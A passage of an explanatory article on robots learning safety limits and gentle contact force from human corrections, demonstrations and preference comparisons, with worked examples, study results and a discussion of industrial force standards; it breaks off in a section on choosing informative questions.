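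The main comparison was with gradient matching, which adjusts the weights until the gradient of B matches both the size and the direction of each correction. It needed 240.38 corrections on average, but the comparison probably overstates the advantage of cutting. Gradient matching used the Adam optimizer, whose steps are usually no larger than its learning rate, which was 0.02 here. If it started from the same guess as the cutting method, with both weights at −2, and took one step per correction, moving the second weight to 1 would take about 150 corrections even if every step went the right way. Its best run took just over 160. A higher learning rate might have narrowed the gap considerably.

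A second simulation had a two-link arm reach through a narrow, curved corridor. The method had five weights to learn and needed 25 to 30 corrections, well below the formula's bound of about 69. In both simulations, a program generated the corrections from the true limit so that they satisfied the assumptions. The results show how fast the method can learn from such corrections, but they don't show whether people's corrections would also satisfy the assumptions.

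### Keyboards and hands

Fifteen people then taught robots in two simulated games and one real task. In the games, they pressed keys to guide a drone through a gate or a robot arm's gripper through a slot. They corrected the robot by touch only in the real task, where a Franka arm poured water into a sink while moving past it. The arm went limp when someone took hold of it, and the robot used the resulting change in its gripper's position and angle as the direction of the correction.

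| Task | Correction | Successful trials | Average corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone through gate, simulated | Keyboard | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Arm through slot, simulated | Keyboard | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring, real arm | Touch | 84.0% | 6.88 |

These results are good for so little feedback, but they are weaker evidence about learning limits than they seem. In the pouring task, a trial succeeded if more than 50 grams of water landed in the sink. Spills didn't count against it, although the limit was meant to prevent them. The robot's cost function also didn't include pouring. It covered only reaching the far side with the pot level, so the learned limit had to make the arm tilt the pot on the way, which means people were in effect using the limit to teach the task.

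The drone learned only part of its limit. All its targets were higher than the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the gate's top edge, and the learned boundary matched only that edge. Xie and colleagues expect this drone to fail if a target is below the gate, which is a reason to doubt that the learned limit would hold across tasks.

The theoretical bound doesn't explain the success rates either. Each game had 20 weights to learn, and a trial counted as a failure after 25 corrections. Even if the acceptable weights filled the largest ball that fits in the starting box, the formula would allow about 342 corrections. After 16 corrections, it guarantees only that the space of possible weights has shrunk to 44% of its original volume. People succeeded much sooner than the bound requires, probably because many different limits were good enough for the few targets in the game. The check for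 misspecification is meant to come after all the corrections the formula allows, which would have been far too late in these games.

### Late and mistaken corrections

The second assumption, that people correct the robot before it crosses the limit, seems reasonable for a car approaching a wall. It is less reliable for a limit on force, which a person may notice only when something bends. In the wiping example, suppose the true limit is 10 newtons and the person reacts at 12. The robot infers that 12 newtons is acceptable and rules out every lower limit, including the true one. It can then no longer learn the true limit, even though the person pushed in the right direction.

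Strictly, the assumption requires the whole planned stretch, as far ahead as the limit's features extend, to be within the limit. But people often step in because they can see where the robot is heading, and if the plan already includes the collision they are trying to prevent, even an early correction can break the assumption. The pendulum avoids this problem because its limit covers only the next moment. A builder who wants a limit to cover more of the plan should check whether typical corrections still come early enough.

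People may also withhold corrections the robot needs. In the study by Wang and colleagues described earlier, they did so more often when the robot was incompetent, and a robot with a badly wrong limit would look incompetent. They can still stop the robot, but in Safe MPC Alignment a stop only resets it and doesn't rule out any weights. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) does learn from stops, but the result is a warning system.

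The other assumption allows for individual mistakes as long as corrections point the right way on average. But the published algorithm makes a cut after each correction, so mistakes cannot average out. Xie and colleagues report that wrong cuts were the main reason for failure in their user studies. In one drone trial, a person pressed "up" by mistake at the beginning and could never get the drone back on course.

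A cut permanently rules out some limits, and later corrections can only choose among those that are left. This is a serious disadvantage compared with learning weights, where the person can push the other way after a bad update and restore the weight.

Averaging corrections wouldn't remove the error anyway if the person's wrist always turned the same way when they pushed. The pouring robot used all six dimensions of the gripper's movement as one direction, so an unsteady wrist could tilt the cut. *BEE* (2026), a method for training robot policies with human interventions, assumes people's corrections are reliable in some dimensions and noisy in others, and weights each dimension separately.

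### Cuts that tolerate mistakes

Xie and colleagues suggest loosening each cut by a small margin or filtering out suspicious corrections first, but they tested neither. Two of them later developed a different remedy in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The robot collects a batch of answers before it discards any candidates. Each candidate gets one vote for every answer it agrees with. If the designer expects at most two false answers in a batch of ten, the robot keeps every candidate with at least eight votes.

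One false answer permanently removes the true candidate under ordinary cutting. Voting guarantees that the true candidate survives as long as no batch contains more false answers than the designer allowed for. However, each batch rules out less, so the person may have to give more answers.

The 2025 experiments used simulated preference comparisons to learn rewards, rather than physical corrections to learn safety limits. In one task, a simulated figure learned to walk and would have earned 472.9 points with a perfect reward.

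| Share of false answers | Usual preference learning | Cutting with votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 444.4 | 459.4 |
| 10% | 421.2 | 441.4 |
| 20% | 401.8 | 447.1 |
| 30% | 277.0 | 417.2 |

In these runs, the allowance for mistakes equaled the true error rate, and the program flipped a fixed share of the answers in each batch. Real mistakes would be spread less evenly. If each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about a third of batches of ten will contain more than the two false answers allowed for, and any such batch can remove the true candidate. With an allowance of three, only about 12% of batches will exceed the limit. A designer should therefore allow for well above the average number of mistakes. In the walking task, an allowance of 30% when the true rate was 20% did little harm.

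Voting on physical corrections requires a batch of them, but people in the pouring study needed only about seven, which wouldn't fill a batch of ten. Batches of five worked about as well as larger ones in the walking task, but the robot would still have to wait for several pushes before it ruled out any limits. It could change its plan temporarily and immediately after each push, and discard limits only when a batch supports it. Late corrections would need the same protection, with a vote on whether each plan was still within the limit, because the votes of a person who always reacts late will rule out the true limit every time.

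## Measuring and teaching force and gentleness

The wiping arm with the 10-newton limit could learn only one kind of gentleness, which was how hard it could press. A person who wants a gentler robot may instead want it, for example, to touch down more slowly or avoid digging in with an edge. Corrections can't teach the robot these other kinds of gentleness unless its features measure them.

### What "gentle" can mean

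| Measure | Definition | Example of when it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | The highest force during a contact | Holding an egg that cracks above a certain load |
| Rate of rise | How quickly the force builds up | Setting a mug down on a glass table |
| Pressure | Force divided by contact area | Touching skin with the edge of a spoon |
| Impulse | Force added up over time | Pressing on a sore muscle for a long time |
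| Stiffness on contact | How much force each millimeter of position error adds | Wiping a table that is higher than the robot expects |

The same force can produce very different pressures. A 12-newton press through a pad of 10 square centimeters produces 1.2 newtons per square centimeter, while the same press through an edge of half a square centimeter produces 24. *Safety of machinery*, a draft from the International Organization for Standardization, also sets limits on energy. It classifies sliding contacts separately because they combine pressing with shear, a sideways drag on the skin.

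Stiffness is a property of the robot, not of any one contact. If a table is a centimeter higher than expected, an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter presses on it with 10 newtons, and an arm with a stiffness of 200 newtons per meter presses with 2. *Imp-ACT* (2026) presents a method that learns from demonstrations how stiff an arm should be in each direction. Over 25 wiping trials, the method's peak force averaged 43.2 newtons, compared with 94.4 for an arm with high fixed stiffness, and both succeeded every time. An arm with low fixed stiffness averaged 45 newtons, so almost all of the reduction came from being softer, not from learning when to be soft.

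Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define gentleness by how force rises. At each time step, the impact is:

impact = max(0, next force − current force)

Suppose a robot finger presses on a block and its sensor reads 0, 5, 12 and 12 newtons at four successive steps. In a second attempt, it reads 0, 4, 8 and 12 newtons. The comparison below assumes 20 steps per second, the rate Huang and colleagues used.

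| Measure | 0, 5, 12, 12 N | 0, 4, 8, 12 N |
|---|---|---|
| Peak force | 12 N | 12 N |
| Sum of all rises | 12 N | 12 N |
| Largest rise in one step | 7 N | 4 N |
| Impulse | 1.45 N·s | 1.20 N·s |
| Penalty used by Huang and colleagues | 11.99 | 11.78 |

The sum of the rises doesn't distinguish the attempts, because it is 12 newtons whenever force climbs from 0 to 12 newtons without dropping, however abruptly. The sum exceeds 12 newtons only if the finger bounces or loses contact and has to press again.

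The penalty in the last row is neither the plain sum nor the maximum. Huang and colleagues discount small rises and count large ones almost in full:

penalty for a rise of m newtons = m / (1 + exp(−2 × (m − 2)))

The total penalty is the sum of these values over all time steps and all the sensors on the hand. A rise of 1 newton adds 0.12, a rise of 2 adds 1, and a rise of 4 adds 3.93. Both attempts get nearly the same penalty because every rise in them is well above 2 newtons. A much slower attempt, with twelve rises of 1 newton, would get a lower penalty of 1.43.

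The penalty also depends on how often the robot reads its sensor. If it took 40 readings a second instead of 20, the second attempt would consist of six rises of 2 newtons and its penalty would be 6.00 instead of 11.78, even though the finger moved the same way. A builder who copies this penalty should therefore convert rises to newtons per second or keep the time step fixed.

Feature choice matters even more when the robot learns from corrections. Suppose someone's push changes the first attempt into the second. If the robot's only force features are peak force and the sum of rises, neither feature changes, so the update rule leaves the weights unchanged. With the largest rise as a feature, the same push produces a difference of −3 newtons, and the robot can learn from it. The largest rise is probably the safer choice for a fragile object, because one sharp knock can damage it. In Huang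 and colleagues' own test of fragility, a block "broke" if any single impact exceeded 3 newtons.

They chose a penalty over a limit because many tasks need a brief high force. Someone hammering a nail has to hit it hard, and a limit low enough to keep the rest of the motion gentle would make the task impossible. But when they rewarded a simulated hand for pressing the block and penalized impact, it learned to avoid touching anything. It learned the task only after they added a reward for contacts whose penalty it couldn't yet predict. A weight learned from corrections carries a similar risk. If people keep correcting an arm for pressing too hard, the weight on force can grow until the best plan is to hover over the table.

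Measuring peak force also requires fast sensors. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, says that contact signals normally include frequencies up to 100 hertz and calls for at least 1,000 readings a second. A robot that records force 30 times a second can miss a 10-millisecond spike.

### Why force is hard to teach by hand

Suppose an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter has a planned path 1 centimeter below the surface of a rigid table. The table stops the arm, so the arm presses on it with 10 newtons. A person thinks this is too hard and pulls up on the gripper with 4 newtons.

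The table now carries only 6 newtons, which may be exactly what the person wants. But the correction doesn't show up in the arm's position or in the total force on the arm. The arm hasn't moved, because the table still holds it in place. The total force hasn't changed, because the table pushed up with 10 newtons before the pull, and now the table pushes up with 6 and the person pulls up with 4.

Even if the robot could measure the pull separately, it would still have to work out how far to raise its planned path. To keep pressing with 6 newtons after the person lets go, it has to raise the path by 4 millimeters. But the formula for the intended trajectory raises it by an amount that depends on μ, which a designer chose for other reasons. If a 4-newton pull raises the path by 10 millimeters, the arm stops pressing. In free space, a push at least shows which way the person wants the arm to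 go, but when the arm is against a surface, the robot has to know its own stiffness to turn the push into an acceptable force.

That stiffness varies with the arm's pose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares contact force with the gap between where a robot was told to go and where it was. When the robot pressed slowly on something rigid, the two were closely related (R² above 0.95). But the vertical stiffness differed by 81% between two arm poses, and the sideways stiffness by 60%. If a 1-centimeter gap means 10 newtons in one pose, it could mean 18 newtons in another.

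Recordings of motion alone leave out the same information. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, point out that a recorded position may depend on the force of the person's hand, so the robot gets a different result when it repeats the motion alone. Conkey and Hermans (2018), in *Learning Task Constraints from Demonstration for Hybrid Force/Position Control*, add that motion doesn't reveal friction. Their robot learned the direction and size of the force it should apply from the forces in a demonstration. (The "constraints" in their title are directions in which the robot controls force instead of position, not safety limits.)

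Repeated demonstrations don't necessarily show how stiff a robot's arm should be. Some methods assume that the arm should be stiff wherever its position varies little across demonstrations. *A Survey of Robot Manipulation in Contact* (Suomalainen, Karayiannidis and Kyrki, 2022) explains that this assumption often fails during contact, because the surface keeps the position nearly the same every time even though the arm needs to be soft.

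Force is also hard to judge from camera images. In a whiteboard-wiping test in *Learning Force-Reactive Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026), images alone did not show whether an eraser was hovering over the board or pressing on it. The researchers moved the board 3 centimeters nearer or farther than in the demonstrations. A standard policy usually left the eraser hovering and erased the strip in only 3 of 10 trials, while a policy that sensed and commanded force succeeded in 8. This is also a reason to doubt that people can judge force from videos of two trajectories.

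The person giving the correction may not feel the contact either. Someone who holds a robot's forearm feels the arm's weight, friction and motors along with whatever the gripper is touching. Someone using remote control may feel nothing at all. Yuan, Held and colleagues (*Force-Modulated Dexterity*, 2026) say that operators can specify a motion but struggle to reproduce the small force adjustments they would make with their own hands.

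### Sensors and devices that help

Where the sensor sits relative to the person's hand largely determines what the robot can learn. In the pressing-arm example, a force sensor in the wrist reads 6 newtons if the person pulls on the arm above the sensor, because only the table's force passes through it. If the person pulls on the gripper, below the sensor, it reads 10 newtons.

| Sensor | What it measures during a correction |
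|---|---|
| In the joints | The push and the contact together |
| In the wrist, with the person's hand above it | The contact alone |
| In the wrist, with the person's hand below it | The push and the contact together |
| On the robot's fingertips | Contact between the fingers and whatever they hold |
| In a handle that the person holds | The push alone |
| In a glove | The force of the person's own hand, with no robot involved |

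Joint sensors can sometimes separate the person's push from the robot's contact with an object, since a push on the forearm loads the joints differently from a contact at the gripper. Fingertip sensors are good for handling eggs and paper cups, but when the robot holds an eraser, they measure its grip more directly than the pressure on the board. For a wiping or massage arm, a wrist sensor with a handle above it seems the best combination. A second sensor in the handle would let the robot record what the person did as well as the resulting force.

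Xu and colleagues built a similar device. A person holds a handle at the end of the arm and pushes while the robot continues its task, so they can feel the motion its policy commands. A six-axis sensor measures contact forces, and a button on the handle records when each correction starts and ends. A small neural network trained on 50 episodes with corrections adds to the robot's existing policy. It outputs changes in position and a target contact force.

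Success rose from 40% to 100% on standing books up on a shelf and from 20% to 70% on fitting a belt around two pulleys, with 20 trials each. When the robot went limp during corrections and the person took over completely, success was 45 and 30 percentage points lower on the two tasks, respectively. An abrupt handover disturbs the contact because the person suddenly has to supply the force the robot was applying. In the last stage of the book task, the robot has to press a book firmly against the shelf. The policy with force never failed at this stage, but without force as an input and output, overall success fell from 70% before the stage to 35% after it.

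Remote control can also give people a sense of touch. In *FAWAM* (2026), a person corrects the robot's arm by moving a second arm, whose motors let them feel the contact. The robot learns when to correct its actions and by how much.

*Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025), a survey of force in robot learning, describes hand guiding as tiring and sometimes slow, with a risk of damaging delicate sensors. Gloves and finger-mounted sensors let people demonstrate a task without moving a heavy arm, but somebody then has to convert the human hand's forces into forces for a robot hand.

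### Learning force from demonstrations

Adeniji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Force*, make that translation with the same kind of magnetic touch sensor on a person's thumb and on the robot's gripper. People gave 30 demonstrations of each of five tasks while cameras tracked their hands. A policy trained on these demonstrations predicts both the motion and the gripping force, and a simple controller tightens or loosens the robot's gripper until the measured force is close to the prediction.

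| Task | Predicted force | Gripper fully open or closed | Gripper copies finger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put soft bread on a plate | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Take one plastic cup from a stack | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Put an egg in a pot | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Put a bag of chips on a plate | 10 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Twist off a bottle cap | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

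The policy that predicted force succeeded 77% of the time overall. All three policies received force readings as an input, so the advantage came from treating force as a target. In a simpler test with bread, the policy did just as well without force readings as an input, although the gripper controller still used them.

When people demonstrated the tasks by remote control instead, a policy that predicted force succeeded in only 21 of 75 trials and never succeeded with the egg. Adeniji and colleagues conclude that the remotely recorded forces were less reliable. The policies also differed in other ways, so the glove may not explain the whole difference. The sensor combined pressing and shear in one number, so the system couldn't learn that a person minds dragging but not pressing.

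*REFORCE* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a glove with force sensors on all five fingertips. One policy learns the motion and finger forces from demonstrations, and a second network, trained on simulated contacts, adjusts the robot's fingers to reach those forces. The researchers set the force limits themselves after repeated trials, choosing 1 newton for a paper cup and 3 for tongs. A trial counted as a safe success if the robot completed the task, stayed below the limit and had at most two fingers that never made contact.

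| Result | Demonstrated motion alone | With a hand-designed force controller | With REFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper cup: safe success | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Paper cup: too much force | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Paper cup: three or more fingers never touched | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tongs: safe success | 50% | 90% | 54.5% |
| Tongs: too much force | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 11 |
| Tongs: three or more fingers never touched | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 11 |

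In the first column, the robot never pressed too hard, but in most of the paper-cup trials it barely touched the cup. A low force reading is therefore poor evidence of gentleness, and a builder who logs force should also log missed contacts. REFORCE's advantage on the cup was only one trial in ten, and the hand-designed controller was clearly better with the tongs.

In Yuan and colleagues' system, a remote operator controls the motion and the robot adjusts it according to the force it senses. The designer chooses the directions in which the robot should give way. When the robot picks up a playing card, for example, a finger retreats if it presses on the table with more than 3 newtons. The researchers compared this approach with a stiff robot and one that gave way equally in all directions.

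| Task and measure | Stiff | Soft in all directions | Soft in chosen directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card: successful pickups | 90.9% | 37.5% | 93.8% |
| Card: share of readings above safe force | 13.0% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Nut and bolt: turns per episode | 23.7 | 17.0 | 20.3 |
| Nut and bolt: share of readings above safe force | 27.4% | 8.0% | 23.3% |
| Screwdriver: turns per episode | 4.2 | 14.6 | 34.7 |

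Softness in the wrong direction can ruin a task, as it did with the card. The "force limits" in this system are only points at which the robot starts to give way, and with the nut and bolt, force was above the safe threshold in almost a quarter of the readings. After ten minutes of practice, four people collected more successful demonstrations per hour with this controller than with the stiff one in all three tasks they tried. For the screwdriver, usable data rose from 12.4 to 30.7 minutes per hour.

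None of these systems learns a reward or a limit. *Feel the Force* produces a policy with a target force, REFORCE learns how to reach a reference force, and *Force-Modulated Dexterity* makes the robot yield according to hand-chosen settings. They can reproduce a 2-newton grip, but a demonstration at 2 newtons doesn't show whether 3 would also have been acceptable. To learn that, the robot needs to know when someone would object.

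### Learning how much force a person accepts

The closest work to this is *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), in which a robot that washes people in bed takes spoken feedback instead of pushes. *PrioriTouch* gives each part of the body a comfort threshold in newtons. If a user says "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot slightly lowers the threshold for the abdomen, moves away, and practices in a simulation of the same scene before it touches the person again.

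It has to practice because its whole arm may be touching the person. Reducing the force on the stomach can increase it on the shoulder, so the robot learns which contacts to put first when it can't satisfy all of them. Each threshold starts at:

starting threshold = 0.7 × pain limit × sensitivity ratio

The pain limit comes from earlier research on injuries. The sensitivity ratio comes from a survey of 98 people, many of whom had limited mobility or disabilities. It compares how often they chose a body part as acceptable for a robot to touch with how often they chose the most popular part. If the pain limit is 100 newtons and people chose a part half as often as the most popular one, the robot starts at 35 newtons.

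This starting point is cautious because no threshold can begin above 70% of the pain limit. But people may reject a touch because it would hurt or because it would be embarrassing, and the ratio doesn't separate these reasons. Lowering the force doesn't make an embarrassing touch acceptable.

Eight people without visible mobility limitations tried the robot, and seven preferred it to a version that prioritized whichever contact was furthest over its threshold. That comparison tests how the robot handles conflicting contacts, not whether its thresholds match what people find comfortable. In another study, 10 of 11 people preferred describing their discomfort to giving a number of newtons, and they found it less demanding. Words may be better than pushes for reporting discomfort because they identify the part of the body, they don't disturb the contact, and people can use them even if they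 can't reach the robot.

Research on other care tasks has mostly used demonstrations. *Digital Modeling of Massage Techniques and Reproduction by Robotic Arms* (2024) describes an arm that reproduces an expert's recorded forces on a soft mannequin, which can't report discomfort. *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) reports that when caregivers used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand supporting the patient rather than the hand wiping. A single force limit for the whole robot would therefore be either too loose for wiping or too tight for support.

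Xu and colleagues showed that hand corrections can teach a policy what force to apply, and Madan and colleagues showed that a robot can use complaints to change a force threshold. Xie and colleagues learned limits from touch, but on a pouring task that did not involve contact force. There seems to be no published study in which people set a limit on an arm's contact force or pressure, either by pushing the arm or through preference comparisons, and researchers then check that limit against what those people accept, so the wiping arm that learns a 10-newton limit from pushes is still hypothetical.

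### Why a learned limit should only tighten a safety limit

Factory robots that work beside people already have fixed contact limits. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives limits for different parts of the body. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the specification's requirements. The limits are based on the onset of pain. They draw on a University of Mainz study of 100 people and 29 body regions, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*.

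The standard distinguishes between quasi-static contact, where the robot traps part of the body, and transient contact, where it bumps someone who can move away. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, says pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for broad or padded surfaces. A contact has to stay within both limits. Padding can make the pressure negligible, but DGUV warns that a soft impact can still overload deeper tissue or knock a person over.

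These limits are much too high to define gentleness. Robotiq, which makes robot grippers, gives 140 newtons as the maximum contact force that ISO/TS 15066 suggests. A single figure can't represent limits that vary across the body, but it is 140 times what Wu and colleagues allowed for a paper cup. The fixed limits are there to prevent pain, while a learned limit can protect the cup or respect what one person finds comfortable. A robot should obey whichever is lower:

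force allowed = the smaller of the fixed limit and the learned limit

If a user teaches the arm to press with at most 10 newtons, the arm uses that as its limit. It also has a fixed limit, which it won't exceed even if mistaken corrections raise the learned limit to 200 newtons.

Learned limits can fail in ways the robot doesn't detect. If people always correct too late, the robot learns a limit that is too high. The robot may also later touch someone other than the person who taught it, and a force within a limit that suits a strong adult could hurt someone frail. DGUV's guide says that nobody should be able to change a robot's safety limits in a way that creates a hazard. A robot that could raise its own limits after a few pushes would let people do that.

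A learned limit counts toward passing the safety test only if the designer builds it as a safety function with the reliability the standards require. DGUV asks for measurements with all other limits on force and speed switched off or replaced by worst-case values, so the robot has to be safe without them.

These standards don't provide a fixed limit for robots that feed, bathe or massage people. The industrial standard excludes medical uses, personal healthcare, service robots open to the public and consumer products (ISO, 2025). Its values may still be a useful upper bound, but a patient may feel pain or bruise at much lower forces than the volunteers did. A builder needs a separate risk assessment to set the fixed limit before the robot starts learning from its user.

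The maximum force can only be lowered so far, because some tasks also need a minimum force. A gripper that holds an egg too loosely drops it, and a robot that supports a patient too weakly may let them roll. If a user's corrections lower the maximum below the force needed for support, the robot should get the patient into a stable position and ask for help, rather than raise the maximum again.

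## How corrections compare with preference comparisons

A person can teach the wiping arm that it presses too hard without touching it. They watch it wipe the table twice, once with 10 newtons and once with 20, and say which they prefer. The robot can learn from this preference comparison in almost the same way as from a push. The main difference is that the robot or its designer picks both trajectories in a comparison, while in a correction one of them is always the trajectory the robot was following when the person stepped in.

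### Each answer cuts the possible weights

If a correction means only that the corrected trajectory is at least as good as the planned one, both kinds of feedback give the robot the same condition on its weights:

weights · (features of better trajectory − features of worse trajectory) ≥ 0

In the mug example, the push raised closeness to the table by 0.40 and lowered uprightness by 0.10, so the condition requires the weight on uprightness to be at most four times the weight on closeness. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the boundary is a straight line through the origin. The push rules out everything on one side of the line and leaves the other side, which is called a half-space.

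Now suppose the robot asks the person to choose between a low path that tilts the mug (closeness 0.70, uprightness 0.50) and a high path that keeps it level (0.30 and 0.90). The person chooses the level one, so the weight on uprightness must be at least as large as the weight on closeness. Scaling all the weights together doesn't change the robot's choices, so only their direction matters. The push alone leaves 50% of all directions possible, and adding the comparison reduces that to about 9%. A second push with the same feature changes would not have ruled out any more directions.

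Jeon and colleagues, who treat feedback as a choice, use the strong version of a correction. They assume the person could have pushed in any other way, so the corrected trajectory must be at least as good as every other bend of the same path. Each of those other bends gives the robot another half-space, while a comparison of two trajectories gives only one.

The paths a person can choose from when correcting a robot all share the same start and end. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world where a robot has to reach a goal without crossing a rug. A demonstration showed that reaching the goal was good, because the person could have gone somewhere else. A correction didn't show this, since every possible correction ended at the goal. The comparison in their example didn't show it either, because both paths ended at the goal, but a designer can fix that by offering a path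 that ends elsewhere.

### What unlimited answers could teach

Larian and colleagues asked how much each kind of feedback could teach if a person gave unlimited, perfect answers. They used the weak version of a correction. In their example grid world, comparisons left the smallest set of possible weights, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

The proof that comparisons are the most informative type of feedback uses the fact that every correction is a comparison between two trajectories that start in the same state, so comparisons can rule out anything that corrections can. Demonstrations show that the best trajectory is better than the others, but they don't show which of two bad ones is better. A stop compares a trajectory with a halted version of it, so it gives no information about features that the robot doesn't meet along the way.

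The proof that comparisons do strictly better than corrections, however, requires pairs of trajectories with different starting states. If the robot always starts from the same place, unlimited corrections and unlimited comparisons cover exactly the same pairs, so comparisons have no advantage. Even with several starting states, comparisons do strictly better only if the order of at least one pair with different starts doesn't already follow from the pairs with the same start.

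Suppose a robot starts with its gripper on the door of one of two cabinets, and one door creaks. Every trajectory from that cabinet includes the creak, so the robot can't learn from corrections how much the noise bothers the person, but it can learn this if the person compares a trajectory from each cabinet. The robot doesn't need this information as long as someone else decides where it starts, because with unlimited corrections it could rank all the trajectories from each cabinet and choose the best one. The information becomes useful only in a new situation, such as when the robot can later choose the cabinet.

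The proof favors corrections by assuming that a person can change the robot's trajectory into any other that starts in the same state. A push on a real arm usually bends the trajectory smoothly and leaves its endpoint fixed. The gap between corrections and comparisons may therefore be wider in practice than in theory, even for a robot with a single starting position.

### What a few answers teach

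With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights. Larian and colleagues repeated the test with one to 20 pieces of feedback, drawing them at random 100 times for each amount. They measured what share of the possible weights remained. Demonstrations ruled out the most at every amount, followed by comparisons, corrections and stops. A single demonstration narrowed the weights to a thin wedge, because it compares the best action in every state along the path with all the alternatives.

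Comparisons came close to demonstrations at about 15 answers but never overtook them, so the crossover the theory predicts must lie beyond 20 answers, at least in this two-feature grid world. Corrections and stops improved much more slowly and leveled off, because later answers tended to add constraints in directions that earlier ones had already covered.

This ranking depends on how the researchers modeled corrections. They drew them at random, and each correction gave one half-space. A person usually corrects a robot because something has gone noticeably wrong, so a real correction may concern a more important feature than a random one.

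A different model reversed the order. Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train one neural network on all three kinds of feedback. The network scores each state the robot passes through, and training adjusts the scores so that a preferred trajectory gets a higher total than its alternative. The alternatives depend on the feedback:

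| Feedback | What the preferred trajectory has to beat |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | Slightly bent versions of the demonstration |
| Correction | The part of the robot's path that the person replaced, and slightly bent versions of the correction |
| Comparison | Only the trajectory the person rejected |

A correction therefore counts as an improvement and also as the best option nearby, even if the person was only rescuing a tilting mug.

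Mehta and Losey tested this method with 15 simulated people who taught a simulated arm to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop. Each gave six pieces of feedback. Corrections alone led to lower regret than comparisons alone or demonstrations alone. Giving two corrections, two comparisons and two demonstrations worked better than giving six of one kind or three each of any two kinds.

Corrections did better than demonstrations partly because of timing. The robot retrained after each correction, so the next one addressed whatever was still wrong, but it received all the demonstrations before it retrained. Comparisons probably did worse because each answer provides so little information. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a choice between two trajectories provides at most one bit. Six such answers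 can distinguish at most 64 possibilities, which isn't many for a neural network that starts with no features.

### Rare events and random pairs

Larian and colleagues also tested whether learned rewards work in new layouts. In one of their two test domains, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering lava. Touching lava had a weight of −8, being next to it −2, distance from the goal −1 and each step −0.05. The researchers generated 50 layouts, kept ten for testing and repeated the whole experiment ten times.

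With randomly chosen feedback, stops led to lower regret than comparisons, even though a stop is in theory the least informative kind of feedback. The simulated stops mostly came just before the robot entered lava. Two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched lava, so most of the comparisons gave no information about the most important weight.

The same would happen with a painful force. Suppose 2% of an arm's trajectories press hard enough to hurt someone. Only 3.9% of random pairs would contain one painful trajectory and one painless one. A person would have to answer about 25 questions, on average, to get one such pair, and after 50 questions there would still be a 14% chance that none had come up. A robot trained this way could agree with nearly all of the person's answers without having learned to avoid painful forces.

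Someone with a stop button responds only to the painful trajectories. They still have to watch about 50 runs to see one, the same number as in 25 comparisons, so they give fewer responses but don't spend less time watching. A real arm also has to come close to hurting someone before it can learn anything.

A better remedy is to choose the pairs deliberately. Larian and colleagues tried a teaching method that first picks layouts, then feedback within them, to add the most new half-spaces. Regret fell to nearly zero for all types of feedback. With this method, stops did worst, needing an average of 12 layouts, compared with 7.5 for comparisons, 6.9 for corrections and 5.5 for demonstrations. In one set of 50 lava layouts, average regret was 0.188 with stops and zero with the other three types.

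That method needs a teacher who already knows the true reward, so a robot can't use it to find out what a person wants. But a designer who suspects that force matters can simulate two trajectories that differ only in peak force and ask the person to compare them. Corrections and stops are still necessary for dangers the designer didn't think of, because the designer wouldn't know to build a pair that tests for them.

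### Ten thousand simulated corrections

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025). They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments: six in which a simulated body learned to move, three driving tasks and one robot arm task. The feedback types were comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, ratings from 1 to 10, scores for groups of similar situations ("descriptions"), and comparisons between two such groups. For each type, they trained a reward on 10,000 examples and then trained a robot to maximize it.

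Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally worked best, and other types of feedback often equaled or beat ordinary comparisons. The rewards learned from corrections and demonstrations matched the true reward less closely, but the closeness of the match was a poor predictor of how well the trained robots performed. In an early trial with one simulated running robot, corrections gave the worst results of five types. Combining any two types other than corrections worked better than using either alone.

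This is weak evidence against pushing a robot, because each simulated correction came from an expert program that took over from the same starting point and ran for up to 50 steps. The researchers kept the result if it scored higher than the original. A small nudge from a person changes the robot's behavior much less. Metz and colleagues say the match with the true reward was poorer because this feedback came from the expert's behavior and not directly from the reward. A network trained on such examples might learn to recognize the expert's style instead of what made its behavior better. People also won't nudge an arm 10,000 times, so the results are of little use for predicting how well a robot would learn from seven corrections.

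### Asking questions a person can answer

A robot that learns from comparisons has to choose which pair of trajectories to show. Bıyık and colleagues examined an earlier method that looks for questions whose answers the robot can't predict. They proved that a pair of identical trajectories is a perfect question by this standard, even though the person has no basis for choosing between them.

They instead choose the question with the most expected information:

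information = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty about the answer

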